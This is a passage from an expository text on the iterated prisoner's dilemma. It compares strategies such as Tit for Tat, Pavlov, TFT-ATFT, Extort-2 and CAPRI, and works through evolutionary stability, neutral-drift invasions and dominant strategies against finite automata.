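| Random | 2.25 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Tit for Tat | 2.25 | 3 | 1 |
| Firm But Fair | 2.75 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Pavlov | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Grim | 1 | 5 | 1 |

After an error, two Tit for Tats take turns exploiting each other. The next error takes them either back to cooperation or into mutual defection, and another error from either state returns them to taking turns. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, no better than two Randoms.

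Pavlov recovers from an error against its copy in two rounds. Against CooperateBot, an error by either player while both are cooperating makes Pavlov start defecting, and an error by either player later makes it stop. It spends half its time in each state and averages 4. Grim never recovers from anything. Its results are the same as DefectBot's, because sooner or later an error turns it into a DefectBot. (A Grim that remembered only the previous round would sometimes resume cooperating with CooperateBot and would average 4.33 there.)

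Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, use almost the same three tests for this game but make the resistance test harder to pass. DefectBot is only one possible exploiter. Tit for Two Tats, which defects after two defections in a row, earns the full 1 point a round against DefectBot. But against Pavlov, a single error starts a four-round cycle in which Tit for Two Tats averages 1.5 points a round and Pavlov averages 2.75. Yi and colleagues therefore require that no opponent can draw a strategy into a repeating cycle in which the opponent scores more.

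They found that none of the 16 non-random strategies that remember one round passes all three tests. Of the 65,536 that remember two rounds, four pass, and these differ in only two situations. The one that recovers best after both players err at once normally plays Tit for Tat. If it defects by mistake, it does the opposite of the opponent's last move until cooperation returns, or until the opponent has defected twice in a row while it cooperated. Yi and colleagues call this TFT-ATFT, for Tit for Tat and anti-Tit for Tat. Firm Pavlov's exceptions to Tit for Tat work on the same principle. Suppose that Alice and Bob both play TFT-ATFT and Alice defects by mistake:

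| Round | Alice | Bob | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects (error) | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 2 | defects | defects | 1, 1 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |

Alice defects a second time because, if she went straight back to cooperating while Bob retaliated, under Tit for Tat's rules they would take turns exploiting each other. If Bob is a CooperateBot, he doesn't retaliate in round 2, and Alice keeps defecting until another error. By the same calculation as for Firm Pavlov, TFT-ATFT spends a third of the match exploiting CooperateBot and averages about 3.67.

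When Yi and colleagues put TFT-ATFT in an evolving population with the 16 one-round strategies, it took over almost completely for 99.3% of 4,854 starting mixtures. It was the only strategy that remembered two rounds, and others with longer memories might have been harder to displace. These results also depend on matches being long. If one move in a thousand goes wrong, most 100-round matches contain no errors, and in those matches two Tit for Tats earn 3 a round.

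### Forcing an advantage

Some strategies go further than resisting exploitation and guarantee themselves the larger share of any gains. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does, by reacting only to the previous round. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies. An extortionate one enforces

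own payoff − 1 = χ × (opponent's payoff − 1),

where χ is greater than 1 and the 1 is the payoff from mutual defection. The Extort-2 strategy has χ = 2. It cooperates with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, ½ after being exploited, ⅓ after exploiting its opponent and 0 after mutual defection.

A short calculation shows how it works. Compare what Extort-2 does in one round with its chance of cooperating in the next. If both players cooperate, that chance falls from 1 to 8/9, a change of −1/9. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because Extort-2 can't stop cooperating more often than it starts. Now set them beside the quantity that ought to be zero under the enforced relation, its own payoff minus twice the opponent's plus 1:

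| Extort-2 / opponent | Change in chance of cooperating | Own payoff − 2 × opponent's + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates / cooperates | −1/9 | −2 |
| cooperates / defects | −1/2 | −9 |
| defects / cooperates | +1/3 | +6 |
| defects / defects | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the right-hand column is 18 times the one beside it. Since the changes average zero, the right-hand column does too, so Extort-2's gain over mutual defection is twice its opponent's. This holds however much the opponent remembers. The early work assumed that opponents also had limited memories, but Akin later proved that the control works without this assumption (Ueda, 2026, *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*).

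Extort-2 averages 3.5 points a round against CooperateBot, which averages 2.25. No strategy can earn more than 2.25 against Extort-2, so an opponent that only tries to raise its own score ends up always cooperating. The opponent can refuse to be extorted by always defecting, which lowers its own average by 1.25 points and Extort-2's by 2.5.

So extortion works against opponents that adapt while the extortioner keeps its strategy fixed. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortion does particularly well when two separate populations evolve against each other, and that it benefits the population that evolves more slowly. This fits the calculation, since the side that adapts gives in to the extortion.

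An extortionate strategy scores badly against a copy of itself. If each player must gain twice as much as the other, both gains must be zero, and each player earns 1 point a round. The same happens against Tit for Tat, which enforces equal payoffs. A population of extortioners therefore scores as low as a population of DefectBots. *The Art of War* reports that Adami and Hintze found zero-determinant strategies to be generally unstable in evolution, but that they can work if they recognise their opponents and play differently against their own kind.

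The 2024 tournament by Knight and colleagues shows how much this matters in a large field:

| Strategy | Rank out of 204 | Points a round | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved lookup table | 1 | 2.944 | 23% |
| Tit for Tat | 69 | 2.638 | 0% |
| Pavlov | 88 | 2.616 | 10% |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 1.821 | 85% |
| DefectBot | 203 | 1.808 | 93% |

Extort-2 spent 65% of its rounds in mutual defection. Knight and colleagues also used the moves in each match to estimate how closely each strategy's behaviour resembled extortion. The top scorers behaved extortionately towards many of the weaker strategies but not towards one another. In earlier work, Knight and colleagues had trained many of these top scorers to maximise points, without programming them to extort.

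Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, prove that a strategy needs only the opponent's last move and its own previous probability of cooperating to enforce any enforceable payoff relation, so a longer memory doesn't let a player enforce more. They also show that a player can guarantee equal payoffs only in an endless game without discounting. If a match may stop, it can end before Tit for Tat has a chance to retaliate against a defection.

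### Partners and rivals

Extort-2 and Tit for Tat both prevent any opponent from outscoring them in the long run, but only Tit for Tat offers its opponent the full reward for cooperating. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund distinguished partners from rivals in their 2015 paper *Partners or rivals?*. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) defines a partner as a strategy that earns 3 a round with its own copy and, if an opponent's defections push it below 3, keeps the opponent below 3 as well. A rival never earns less than its opponent. Partners do well in large populations, and rivals do well in head-to-head matches. DefectBot and the extortioners are rivals, while Tit for Tat is both a partner and a rival if nobody makes mistakes.

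The definition of a partner covers every possible opponent, but testing a strategy against a few naive ones is sometimes enough to show whether it qualifies. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) concerns strategies that react only to the opponent's last n moves. Against any such strategy, at least one best response depends only on the responder's own last n moves, which makes it naive. When n is 1, the only patterns to test are always cooperating, always defecting and alternating.

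Generous Tit for Tat forgives a defection with probability q. Against it, constant cooperation earns 3 a round, constant defection earns 1 + 4q, and alternating between the two earns (5 + 3q)/2. Alternating reaches 3 when q is ⅓, and constant defection reaches it only when q is ½. So no opponent can earn more than 3 if q is at most ⅓, and Murase and Baek's general formula gives the same limit for partners. This generosity lets two copies recover from errors, but it also stops Generous Tit for Tat from being a rival. With q just under ⅓, it earns about 0.67 a round against DefectBot.

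When players can make mistakes, a strategy has to forgive accidental defections and punish deliberate ones without being able to tell them apart. Murase and Baek call strategies that are both partners and rivals friendly rivals. Among non-random strategies, none that remember one round are friendly rivals, and eight that remember two rounds are. Using a supercomputer, they counted about 7 trillion among the 18 quintillion that remember three rounds. Longer memory doesn't give a player more control over payoffs, but it helps two copies of a strategy return to cooperation safely.

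Murase and Baek single out a friendly rival that they call CAPRI, after the initials of its five rules:

- Cooperate as long as both players have been cooperating.
- Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
- Punish an opponent's defection by defecting once.
- Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
- In all other cases, defect.

When two CAPRI players meet, a mistake leaves each player only one point worse off. The player who made the mistake earns 5 and then 0, the other earns 0 and then 5, and both cooperate again in the third round. A player can safely announce that it uses CAPRI, because knowing this doesn't help an opponent outscore it.

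### Should a strategy have to exploit CooperateBot?

The definitions of a partner and a rival don't include exploiting naive cooperators. Yi and colleagues test for this separately, as do Murase and Baek, mainly because CooperateBots can spread by chance if they aren't exploited, which lets DefectBots invade. About 61% of the friendly rivals that remember three rounds also pass this test.

The direct argument for testing whether a strategy exploits CooperateBot is that a player who always cooperates with it gives up 2 points a round. How much this matters depends on how common CooperateBots are. In a tournament of 204 strategies with one CooperateBot, exploiting it fully adds about 0.01 to a strategy's average score per round. If a quarter of the opponents are CooperateBots, exploiting them adds 0.5.

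Errors strengthen the case, because a player can identify a CooperateBot without defecting on purpose. It can wait until it first defects by accident and see how the opponent responds. TFT-ATFT and Firm Pavlov (if it opens with cooperation) never defect first on purpose. The accident would trigger Grim whether or not the player was testing its opponent, so the test does no additional harm.

A strategy can still lose points after an accidental defection, because an opponent that doesn't retaliate at once may do so later. CAPRI accepts punishment after its own mistake, but if none comes, its last rule is to defect. This works very well against CooperateBot. No single later error ends the exploitation, so CAPRI averages close to 5 points when errors are rare. The same rule does badly against Tit for Two Tats, which forgives the accident but eventually retaliates when CAPRI keeps defecting. Both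 then defect until CAPRI cooperates by mistake. They spend half the match defecting against each other and average 2 points each.

TFT-ATFT is less thorough with CooperateBot but gets on better with Tit for Two Tats. After an accident it defects twice more, meets retaliation and goes back to cooperating, so its long-run average stays close to 3. Here are the two side by side, again calculated from their rules:

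| Strategy | CooperateBot | Tit for Two Tats |
|---|---|---|
| TFT-ATFT | 3.67 | 3 |
| CAPRI | 5 | 2 |

If the two strategies do equally well against everyone else, CAPRI scores higher only if there are more than three CooperateBots for every four Tit for Two Tats. Both strategies pass all of Yi and colleagues' tests, so the tests don't help in choosing between them. A fairer version of the tests would also check how a strategy treats forgiving opponents that eventually retaliate. In the source-code game, PrudentBot can inspect its opponent's program, so it doesn't need to provoke the opponent to learn how it will respond.

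The moral objection is harder to fit into the tests. The usual reply, as in the cold virus example, is that the payoffs should already include any concern for the other player. Suppose a player values each of its opponent's points at a fraction a of its own. Cooperating with CooperateBot is then worth 3 + 3a and exploiting it is worth 5, so the player prefers to cooperate if a is above ⅔. But cooperating with DefectBot is worth 5a and defecting is worth 1 + a, so any player with a above ¼ would also cooperate with DefectBot and be exploited. Few people who object to exploiting a trusting partner would want that. Their concern seems to depend on how the other player behaves, which a fixed weight on that player's points can't capture.

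## Does selection among strategies settle which opponents count?

Whether it is worth exploiting CooperateBots depends on how many of them there are, which someone still has to specify. One proposal is to derive this number from the strategies' own results. Players tend to drop strategies that lose and copy ones that win, so an opponent that does badly should become rare, and after a while it hardly matters how anyone plays against it.

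Selection would remove some awkward opponents. One of them cooperates until the other player first cooperates, then defects forever. Adding it to the list changed which strategy had the lowest maximum regret. But it averages only 1 point a round against both Tit for Tat and its own copy, so it would soon disappear from a population where most players earn 3.

### Shares that follow scores

The usual model is the proportional-fitness rule introduced earlier. If f(X) is the share of strategy X in one generation, its share in the next is

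f′(X) = f(X) × w(X) / w̄,

where w̄ is the population's average score. The continuous-time version of this rule is the replicator dynamics.

Axelrod applied the rule to his second tournament, using the match scores he already had. He called the simulation ecological rather than evolutionary because the mix of strategies changed but no new ones appeared. The eleven lowest-ranked programs fell to half their original share within five generations. By the fiftieth generation, the bottom third of the field had almost vanished and most of the middle third was shrinking. Tit for Tat began with a slight lead and never lost it. After a thousand generations it was the most common program and still the fastest growing.

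Harrington's program, the exploiter that had finished eighth, gained a larger share of the population for about two hundred generations. Then the programs it exploited began to die out, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct.

A small example shows the same thing. Suppose a population starts with 40% CooperateBot, 20% DefectBot, 20% Tit for Tat, 10% Grim and 10% probers. By the long-run payoffs worked out earlier, these strategies score 2.1, 2.6, 2.6, 2.4 and 3.2 respectively, and the population average is 2.44. The probers' share therefore rises from 10% to 10% × 3.2/2.44, or 13.1%. The table continues the calculation, with shares in per cent. The last column gives the prober's score minus Tit for Tat's.

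| Generation | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Tit for Tat | Grim | Prober | Prober's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | +0.60 |
| 1 | 34.4 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 9.8 | 13.1 | +0.49 |
| 2 | 28.7 | 21.4 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 17.0 | +0.38 |
| 3 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 21.8 | +0.27 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 16.8 | 29.5 | 8.8 | 27.4 | +0.17 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 12.3 | 33.7 | 8.0 | 33.4 | +0.09 |
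| 6 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 38.1 | 6.9 | 39.0 | +0.03 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 42.0 | 5.5 | 43.4 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 44.8 | 4.1 | 46.3 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 48.0 | 2.1 | 48.8 | −0.02 |

As before, the prober's lead over Tit for Tat is twice the difference between the shares of CooperateBot and Grim. CooperateBot earns 0 against DefectBots and probers while Grim earns 1, so the CooperateBots disappear faster. By generation 7 the Grims outnumber them and Tit for Tat outscores the prober. Tit for Tat's share overtakes the prober's in generation 13. Soon only Tit for Tat and the prober are left, at almost exactly half each. Both now earn 3 in every match, so the shares stop changing. Without Grims, the prober's lead would have shrunk to nothing but never reversed.

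The outcome also depends on the starting shares. If CooperateBot begins with 10% and Grim with 40%, with the other shares unchanged, the prober starts 0.6 points behind Tit for Tat instead of ahead. The prober dies out along with DefectBot, leaving a population of a little over half Grim, nearly two-fifths Tit for Tat and about 9% CooperateBot. In both cases selection removes DefectBot and everyone ends up cooperating, but in the first case the prober makes up half the population.

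Long-run averages leave out the small loss a prober takes from its test. In a match of exactly 100 rounds, it loses one point out of about 300 against Tit for Tat and against other probers. Once no exploitable strategies are left, selection removes the probers, halving the ratio of probers to Tit for Tats about every 200 generations. Neill's Firm Pavlov lost its tendency to exploit for the same kind of reason. But only the probers keep CooperateBots out, because a CooperateBot among Tit for Tats alone does as well as they do.

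### When is a strategy safe from newcomers?

If new strategies can appear, a population that has settled down may be disturbed again. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that can keep out any newcomer that starts out rare. Writing w(Y | X) for what Y earns against X, strategy X is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy Y, either

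- w(X | X) > w(Y | X), or
- w(X | X) = w(Y | X) and w(X | Y) > w(Y | Y).

While Y is rare, almost every match is against X, so the first comparison matters most. The second comparison, which covers the occasional matches against Y, matters only if the first is a tie.

Theorists disagreed for years about whether Tit for Tat is stable, partly because they used different definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* sets four of them side by side. In each of them X passes if it does strictly better against itself than Y does. They differ in what they require if Y ties:

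| Definition | If Y does as well against X as X does |
|---|---|
| Axelrod | nothing more |
| Bendor and Swistak | X must do at least as well against Y as Y does |
| Maynard Smith | X must do better against Y than Y does |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | X must do at least as well as Y against every third strategy |

Tit for Tat passes Axelrod's test if δ, the chance of another round, is at least ⅔. It fails Maynard Smith's test because CooperateBot ties with it in every comparison.

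Any strategy without randomness has the same problem as Tit for Tat. If we change what it does only in a situation that never arises when it plays its own copy, the altered version plays exactly as the original does against both versions, so the original can't beat it. For example, DefectBot can't beat a suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects first and then copies, because suspicious Tit for Tat never cooperates with DefectBot or with another suspicious Tit for Tat.

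Such ties matter because a general result about selection excludes them. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) proves that small invasions die out exponentially fast if every alternative scores strictly less against the residents, and uses this to show that a version of the game in which play can restart has stable outcomes. In the ordinary repeated game without errors, some alternative always ties, so the result does not apply.

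A third strategy can break a tie between two others. Suppose that almost everyone plays Tit for Tat, and that mutation keeps producing a few Tit for Two Tats and a few suspicious Tit for Tats. Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats both earn 3 against Tit for Tat. Against a suspicious Tit for Tat, Tit for Tat averages 2.5 because the two take turns defecting, while Tit for Two Tats earns 3 because it does not retaliate for the opening defection. Tit for Two Tats therefore spreads, and strategies like Tester can then exploit it.

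Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that no strategy without randomness is evolutionarily stable when the future counts for enough. For any resident strategy, there is a mutant that plays differently only after some unusual move by the opponent. A third strategy can make that move, then cooperate forever if it gets the mutant's reply and defect forever if it gets the residents' reply. However rare the third strategy is, the mutant then scores more than the residents. By the time Lorberbaum, Bohning and colleagues published *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* (2002), a series of papers had shown that no strategy, random or not, is evolutionarily stable when players keep meeting for long enough.

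These proofs use the same sort of tailor-made opponent that made every strategy a best response to something. Selection keeps such opponents rare, but they still matter, contrary to what was expected, because they can give one of two otherwise tied strategies an advantage without ever becoming common.

Errors change the result because, if any move can go wrong, every situation sometimes arises, and any difference between two strategies eventually shows in their play. Boyd proves in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a strategy without randomness can then be stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Tit for Tat fails this test because it retaliates when its copy has just retaliated for an accidental defection, although cooperating would end the retaliation. DefectBot passes because nothing a player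 does will ever make a DefectBot cooperate, so errors can make a strategy stable without favouring cooperation.

### How large a share does a strategy need?

Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak showed that seemingly conflicting claims about Tit for Tat were compatible because they used different definitions. They then compared strategies by the share of the population each needs to be stable. Under a standard evolutionary rule, strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate need the smallest share. The less a strategy earns against a copy of itself, the larger the share it needs, and pure defection needs the largest.

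A simple case makes the pattern plain. Suppose that a strategy earns v a round with its own copy and holds a share p of the population. The rest recognise one another, like Handshake, and earn 3 a round among themselves. The two sides always defect against each other, earning 1. The residents then average vp + (1 − p) and the invaders p + 3(1 − p), so the residents do better when

p > 2/(v + 1).

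Tit for Tat earns 3 with its copy and does better than these invaders only when it makes up more than half the population. A strategy that earned 2 with its copy would have to make up more than two-thirds. DefectBot earns only 1 with its copy, so it can never do better than the invaders, however few they are.

The contrast is nearly as great when the only rivals are Tit for Tat and DefectBot. With δ = 0.99, Tit for Tat scores 300 against a copy of itself and 99 against DefectBot. DefectBot scores 104 against Tit for Tat and 100 against a copy of itself. Tit for Tat therefore has the higher average, and displaces DefectBot, once its share of the population exceeds 1/197, or about 0.5%.

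This is the best argument that selection favours retaliators. Cooperation based on retaliation is easier to reach than mutual defection and survives larger shocks. It may still not last, because a population can also leave an equilibrium through small steps that selection doesn't act against.

### Invasion by way of a harmless mutant

When two strategies earn the same payoff, their shares of the population can still change by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. In a population of N players, a single newcomer that does exactly as well as everyone else has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over. Such newcomers nearly always die out, but if they keep arriving, one will sooner or later become common.

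DefectBot can't invade a population of Tit for Tats directly. But CooperateBots can drift in, because Tit for Tat doesn't punish them, and once there are enough of them DefectBot can exploit them. García and van Veelen (2018) call this an indirect invasion, and argue in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that populations usually leave an equilibrium this way.

Neutral drift can also lead from defection to cooperation. In a population of DefectBots, suspicious Tit for Tat is neutral, so it can drift in. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies its opponent after that can then establish mutual cooperation with suspicious Tit for Tat. Its first cooperation leads suspicious Tit for Tat to cooperate in the second round, and its second prevents the pair from alternating between cooperation and defection.

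In their simulations, García and van Veelen used a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5 and a δ of 0.75, so that matches lasted four rounds on average. With those values one can work out how far the drift has to go:

- A few DefectBots can enter a population of Tit for Tats and CooperateBots when CooperateBots exceed 5/9 of it, or about 56%.
- After the CooperateBots have gone, Tit for Tat still recovers if it holds more than a sixth of what is left. If it holds less, DefectBot takes over.
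- A few of the strategies that cooperate twice can enter a population of DefectBots when suspicious Tit for Tats exceed about 26% of it.

García and van Veelen state that a path of this kind leads out of every equilibrium, however complicated the strategy. A recognition test doesn't prevent this. In a population consisting only of probers, a mutant might defect in the first round and cooperate in every later round. Probers treat it as one of themselves because of its opening defection, so it can spread by drift. A strategy with the same opening can then exploit it.

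To check that this happens in practice, they simulated strategies as finite state machines with no limit on the number of states. Every player started as a DefectBot. In each generation, the players met in random pairs and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Each offspring had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mutation, which added a state, deleted a state, or changed what the machine did in an existing state. An algorithm calculated the most any opponent could earn against a given machine. If a copy of the machine earned that much against it, the machine was in equilibrium with itself.

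In large populations the simulation spent nearly all its time at such equilibria but kept moving from one to another, with cooperation rising and collapsing. Indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the exits in populations above 500 and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. García and van Veelen conclude that cleverer strategies won't end the cycle.

"No strategy can win" here means that no strategy lasts forever. A population that cooperated 99% of the time, with brief collapses, would satisfy the theorem, and most people would still say that cooperation had done well. How long each phase lasts depends on which mutants appear and how often. The theory also concerns play without errors, where many strategies tie.

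### What Pavlov does about CooperateBots

With errors, CooperateBots can spread among Tit for Tats even without luck. The table adds payoffs against Tit for Tat and Pavlov to the earlier ones for long matches with rare errors. Each row shows what one strategy earns per round against the opponent in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Tit for Tat | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
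| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tit for Tat | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Pavlov | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

Two Tit for Tats repeatedly retaliate against each other and average 2.25 points a round, while a CooperateBot among them earns 3, so selection favours the CooperateBot. Among Pavlovs, the CooperateBot earns only 1.5, because they exploit it for half the match.

Pavlov can't establish cooperation among DefectBots by itself, since it earns 0.5 against a DefectBot, while another DefectBot would earn 1. Tit for Tat can establish it, because it does no worse than DefectBot against DefectBots and better against other Tit for Tat players. Pavlov can then replace Tit for Tat. It earns the same as Tit for Tat while it is rare, and more once Pavlov players start to meet each other.

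Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, ran long simulations with mutation, selection and many strategies that choose their moves partly at random. They reported that Pavlov did unexpectedly well. It had two advantages over Tit for Tat: it recovers from mistakes, and it stops unconditional cooperators from becoming common and attracting defectors.

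Pavlov's weakness is that DefectBot can invade it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DefectBot averages 3 against Pavlov, the same as two Pavlovs earn together. DefectBot therefore ties with Pavlov while it is rare, then spreads because it scores more against another DefectBot than Pavlov does. Lowering the temptation payoff to 4 reduces DefectBot's average to 2.5, which lets Pavlov keep it out. Pavlov can also keep it out under the usual payoffs if it returns to cooperation after mutual defection only with probability x, slightly below 1. DefectBot then averages 1 + 4x/(1 + x), which is 2.89 when x is 0.9, and two such Pavlovs still recover from an error within a few rounds. Pavlov's stability thus depends on the presence of errors and on either suitable payoffs or a small change to its rule.

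*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* shows what happens without Pavlov. It models a population of 100 players with a 1% error rate and four strategies that can respond only to the opponent's last move: DefectBot, Tit for Tat, CooperateBot and a contrary strategy that does the opposite of what its opponent just did. The population tends to go from DefectBot to Tit for Tat to CooperateBot and back to DefectBot, sometimes by way of the contrary strategy. With the main example's parameters, DefectBot is the most common of the four over time.

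### A player that works out whom it is facing

Lee, Harper and Fryer tested the same kind of succession in *The Art of War*, but added an "information player" that infers its opponent's strategy. For the first ten rounds against each opponent, it picks whichever move will reveal most about the opponent's four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, regardless of how the move scores. Because information players all follow this rule, two of them can recognise each other from their opening moves, often within three rounds if there are no errors, and from then on they cooperate. Against any other opponent, an information player uses the strategy that should most increase its side's average score relative to the other side's, and it keeps updating its estimates.

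Lee, Harper and Fryer put a single newcomer into a population of another strategy, with occasional errors, and recorded how often it took over. The table below gives this frequency as a multiple of what a neutral newcomer would achieve, so 1 means no advantage. Each column is for a different resident strategy.

| Newcomer | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Tit for Tat | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | – | 0 | 49.5 | 0 |
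| DefectBot | 59.4 | – | 0 | 0.05 |
| Tit for Tat | 0 | 3.7 | – | 0 |
| Pavlov | 34.7 | 0 | 7.1 | – |
| Information player | 58.1 | 5.5 | 43.6 | 2.0 |

The first four rows confirm most of the payoff calculation above. CooperateBots invade Tit for Tats easily but never Pavlovs. DefectBot does badly against Pavlov here because the payoffs are those of a donation game instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a donation game, a player who cooperates gives up some points to give the other player a larger number.

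None of the other strategies in the main experiment invaded the information player. It did well partly because it adapts to its own share of the population. When its side is small, it meets mostly outsiders and has to get along with them. When its side is in the majority, it can defect against outsiders and lose little, because nearly everyone it meets is on its own side and they cooperate with each other. No fixed strategy does both. Even against Pavlov alone, a cooperative zero-determinant strategy does better than DefectBot when it is rare and worse when it is common.

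The experiment favoured the information player in several ways. Every player had a permanent identity number, so what the information player learned in ten rounds of investigation could help it in many later encounters. Only two strategies were present at a time, and every rival remembered only one round. No rival imitated the ten-round opening and then defected, though Lee, Harper and Fryer mention that such mimicry might let a strategy invade. They also report that gathering information may not be worthwhile in a very small population.

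### Invading and holding on are different skills

Knight and colleagues tested 164 strategies, including programs trained for tournaments, in pairs using a Moran process. At each step, one player reproduces, with a chance proportional to its score, and its offspring replaces a player picked at random. Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over. They tried populations of 2 to 14 players and started each strategy as a single player, as half the population, and as all but one of the players.

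With 14 players, a neutral newcomer has a 7.1% chance of taking over. The most successful newcomer, a finite state machine trained earlier to score well in tournaments, took over 21.0% of the time on average. The lookup table that won the 2017 tournament came third with 20.1%. Neither is in the top sixteen at keeping newcomers out, which a neutral strategy would do 92.9% of the time. Collective Strategy was the best at this, with a 99.8% success rate. It cooperates on the first move and defects on the second, then cooperates only with opponents that did the same, and defects permanently if they later defect.

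The difference comes from whom each player meets. A lone newcomer plays only against strangers, so it needs to cooperate with them. A resident facing one newcomer plays almost entirely against its own copies, so being hostile to strangers barely lowers its score.

Knight and colleagues also trained three machines to take over a population in which they started as half the players. Two of them evolved passwords, although the training didn't require one. One uses two cooperations and a defection, and the other uses a cooperation and two defections. The third, trained with 1% errors, evolved no password. It generally cooperates but tolerates only a few defections, which made it better at invading and worse at resisting invasion than the other two.

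Population size had a large effect on the rankings when populations were small. With only two players, the strategy that outscores its opponent is more likely to take over, and DefectBot ranked second, but as a newcomer in a population of 14 it ranked 101st. Extort-2 fell from 43rd to 152nd. These rankings average over pairwise contests with no mutation, so they don't show the indirect invasions that García and van Veelen found. Resisting 99.8% of direct invasions doesn't protect a strategy from a neutral mutant that gives the password but no longer checks for defections.

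### Mutation puts naive players back

García and van Veelen suggest that the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise than on how sophisticated the strategies are. A modeller has to choose which mutants can appear and how often, and this choice affects how many naive players a population contains.

Suppose that only CooperateBot, DefectBot and Tit for Tat exist, and that each newborn has a small probability m of turning into each of the two strategies its parent didn't have. In a very large population without errors, using long-run average payoffs, two forces act on the CooperateBots. Mutation tends to make them as common as Tit for Tats. The few DefectBots around hold them back, because CooperateBot earns 0 from a DefectBot and Tit for Tat earns 1. If c is the CooperateBots' share, the DefectBots settle at a share of about 3m/(2 − 4c), and the two forces balance when

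2(1 − 2c)² = c(1 − c).

The solution below one half is c = ⅓, so a third of the population ends up as CooperateBots, however rare mutation is. The mutation rate drops out because rarer mutation produces fewer CooperateBots but also fewer DefectBots to exploit them.

The outcome still depends on the mix of mutants. The CooperateBots' share rises to about 46% if mutation produces them four times as often as each of the other strategies, and falls to about 21% if it produces DefectBots four times as often instead. If mutation can also produce probers, the first prober to enter the original population outscores Tit for Tat by two-thirds of a point a round, and the CooperateBots start to decline.

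*Observations on Cooperation* (2020) makes the assumption about naive players explicit. Its model includes a small proportion of players who stick to particular strategies whatever they earn. An outcome counts as stable if it survives as that proportion shrinks towards zero. Whether it survives may depend on which strategies those players are committed to, so a stricter version of the test requires the outcome to survive for every possible set of commitments.

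## What can a strategy guarantee when the population is unknown?

Evolutionary models still leave the modeller to choose the share of naive players, so a player might look for a strategy that doesn't depend on knowing the shares. A strategy that is a best response to every opponent on a list has the highest score in any population drawn from that list. No such strategy exists for a list with both CooperateBot and Grim, because the only way to tell them apart is to defect, which provokes Grim. But one does exist for some other lists, including infinite ones.

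### Opponents that a player can always win back

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, study a player with unlimited computing power whose opponent is a connected finite state machine, meaning one that the player's moves can take from any state to any other. They show that the player has a dominant strategy, one that is a best response to every such opponent.

Tit for Tat is connected because the other player can move it from its cooperating state to its defecting state and back. Pavlov is connected for the same reason, and CooperateBot and DefectBot are connected because they have only one state each. Grim is not connected because it cannot return from its defecting state to its cooperating state. The prober is not connected either, because it never stops exploiting an opponent that it has classified as a CooperateBot.

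A player can recover from any mistake against a connected opponent. A patient player can try longer and longer patterns of moves, see what each one scores, and return to the best pattern found so far. If it experiments more and more rarely, the points it loses by experimenting don't lower its long-run average. A dominant strategy therefore averages 5 points a round against CooperateBot, 1 against DefectBot, and 3 against both Tit for Tat and Pavlov. The prober gets the same averages against the first three opponents but only 2 against Pavlov.

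### Free exploration

Fortnow and Whang (1994), in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, keep Grim in the class and lower the standard instead, allowing the player a "grace period" to learn about the opponent. A strategy is eventually optimal against an opponent if, for some number of rounds k, no strategy that makes the same first k moves earns more in the long run. It is eventually dominant if it is eventually optimal against every opponent in the class, though k may differ between opponents. Fortnow and Whang prove that some computer program is eventually dominant against all finite automata, connected or not.

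Their program first tries to drive the automaton into a connected group of states that it can't leave, and then proceeds as in Gilboa and Samet's proof. For Grim, that group is permanent defection. The program then gets 1 point a round, while a player who had never defected would get 3. It still passes the test, because no player could do better once Grim has been provoked.

This standard always favours probing. If the class consists of CooperateBot, DefectBot, Tit for Tat and Grim, the prober is eventually dominant. Tit for Tat is not, because it keeps getting 3 points a round against CooperateBot when it could switch to defection at any time and get 5. The same is true for a population of 99 Grims and one CooperateBot, although Tit for Tat scores almost 2 points a round more than the prober there. The prober loses these points by provoking Grim, but the exploration period leaves them out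 of the score.

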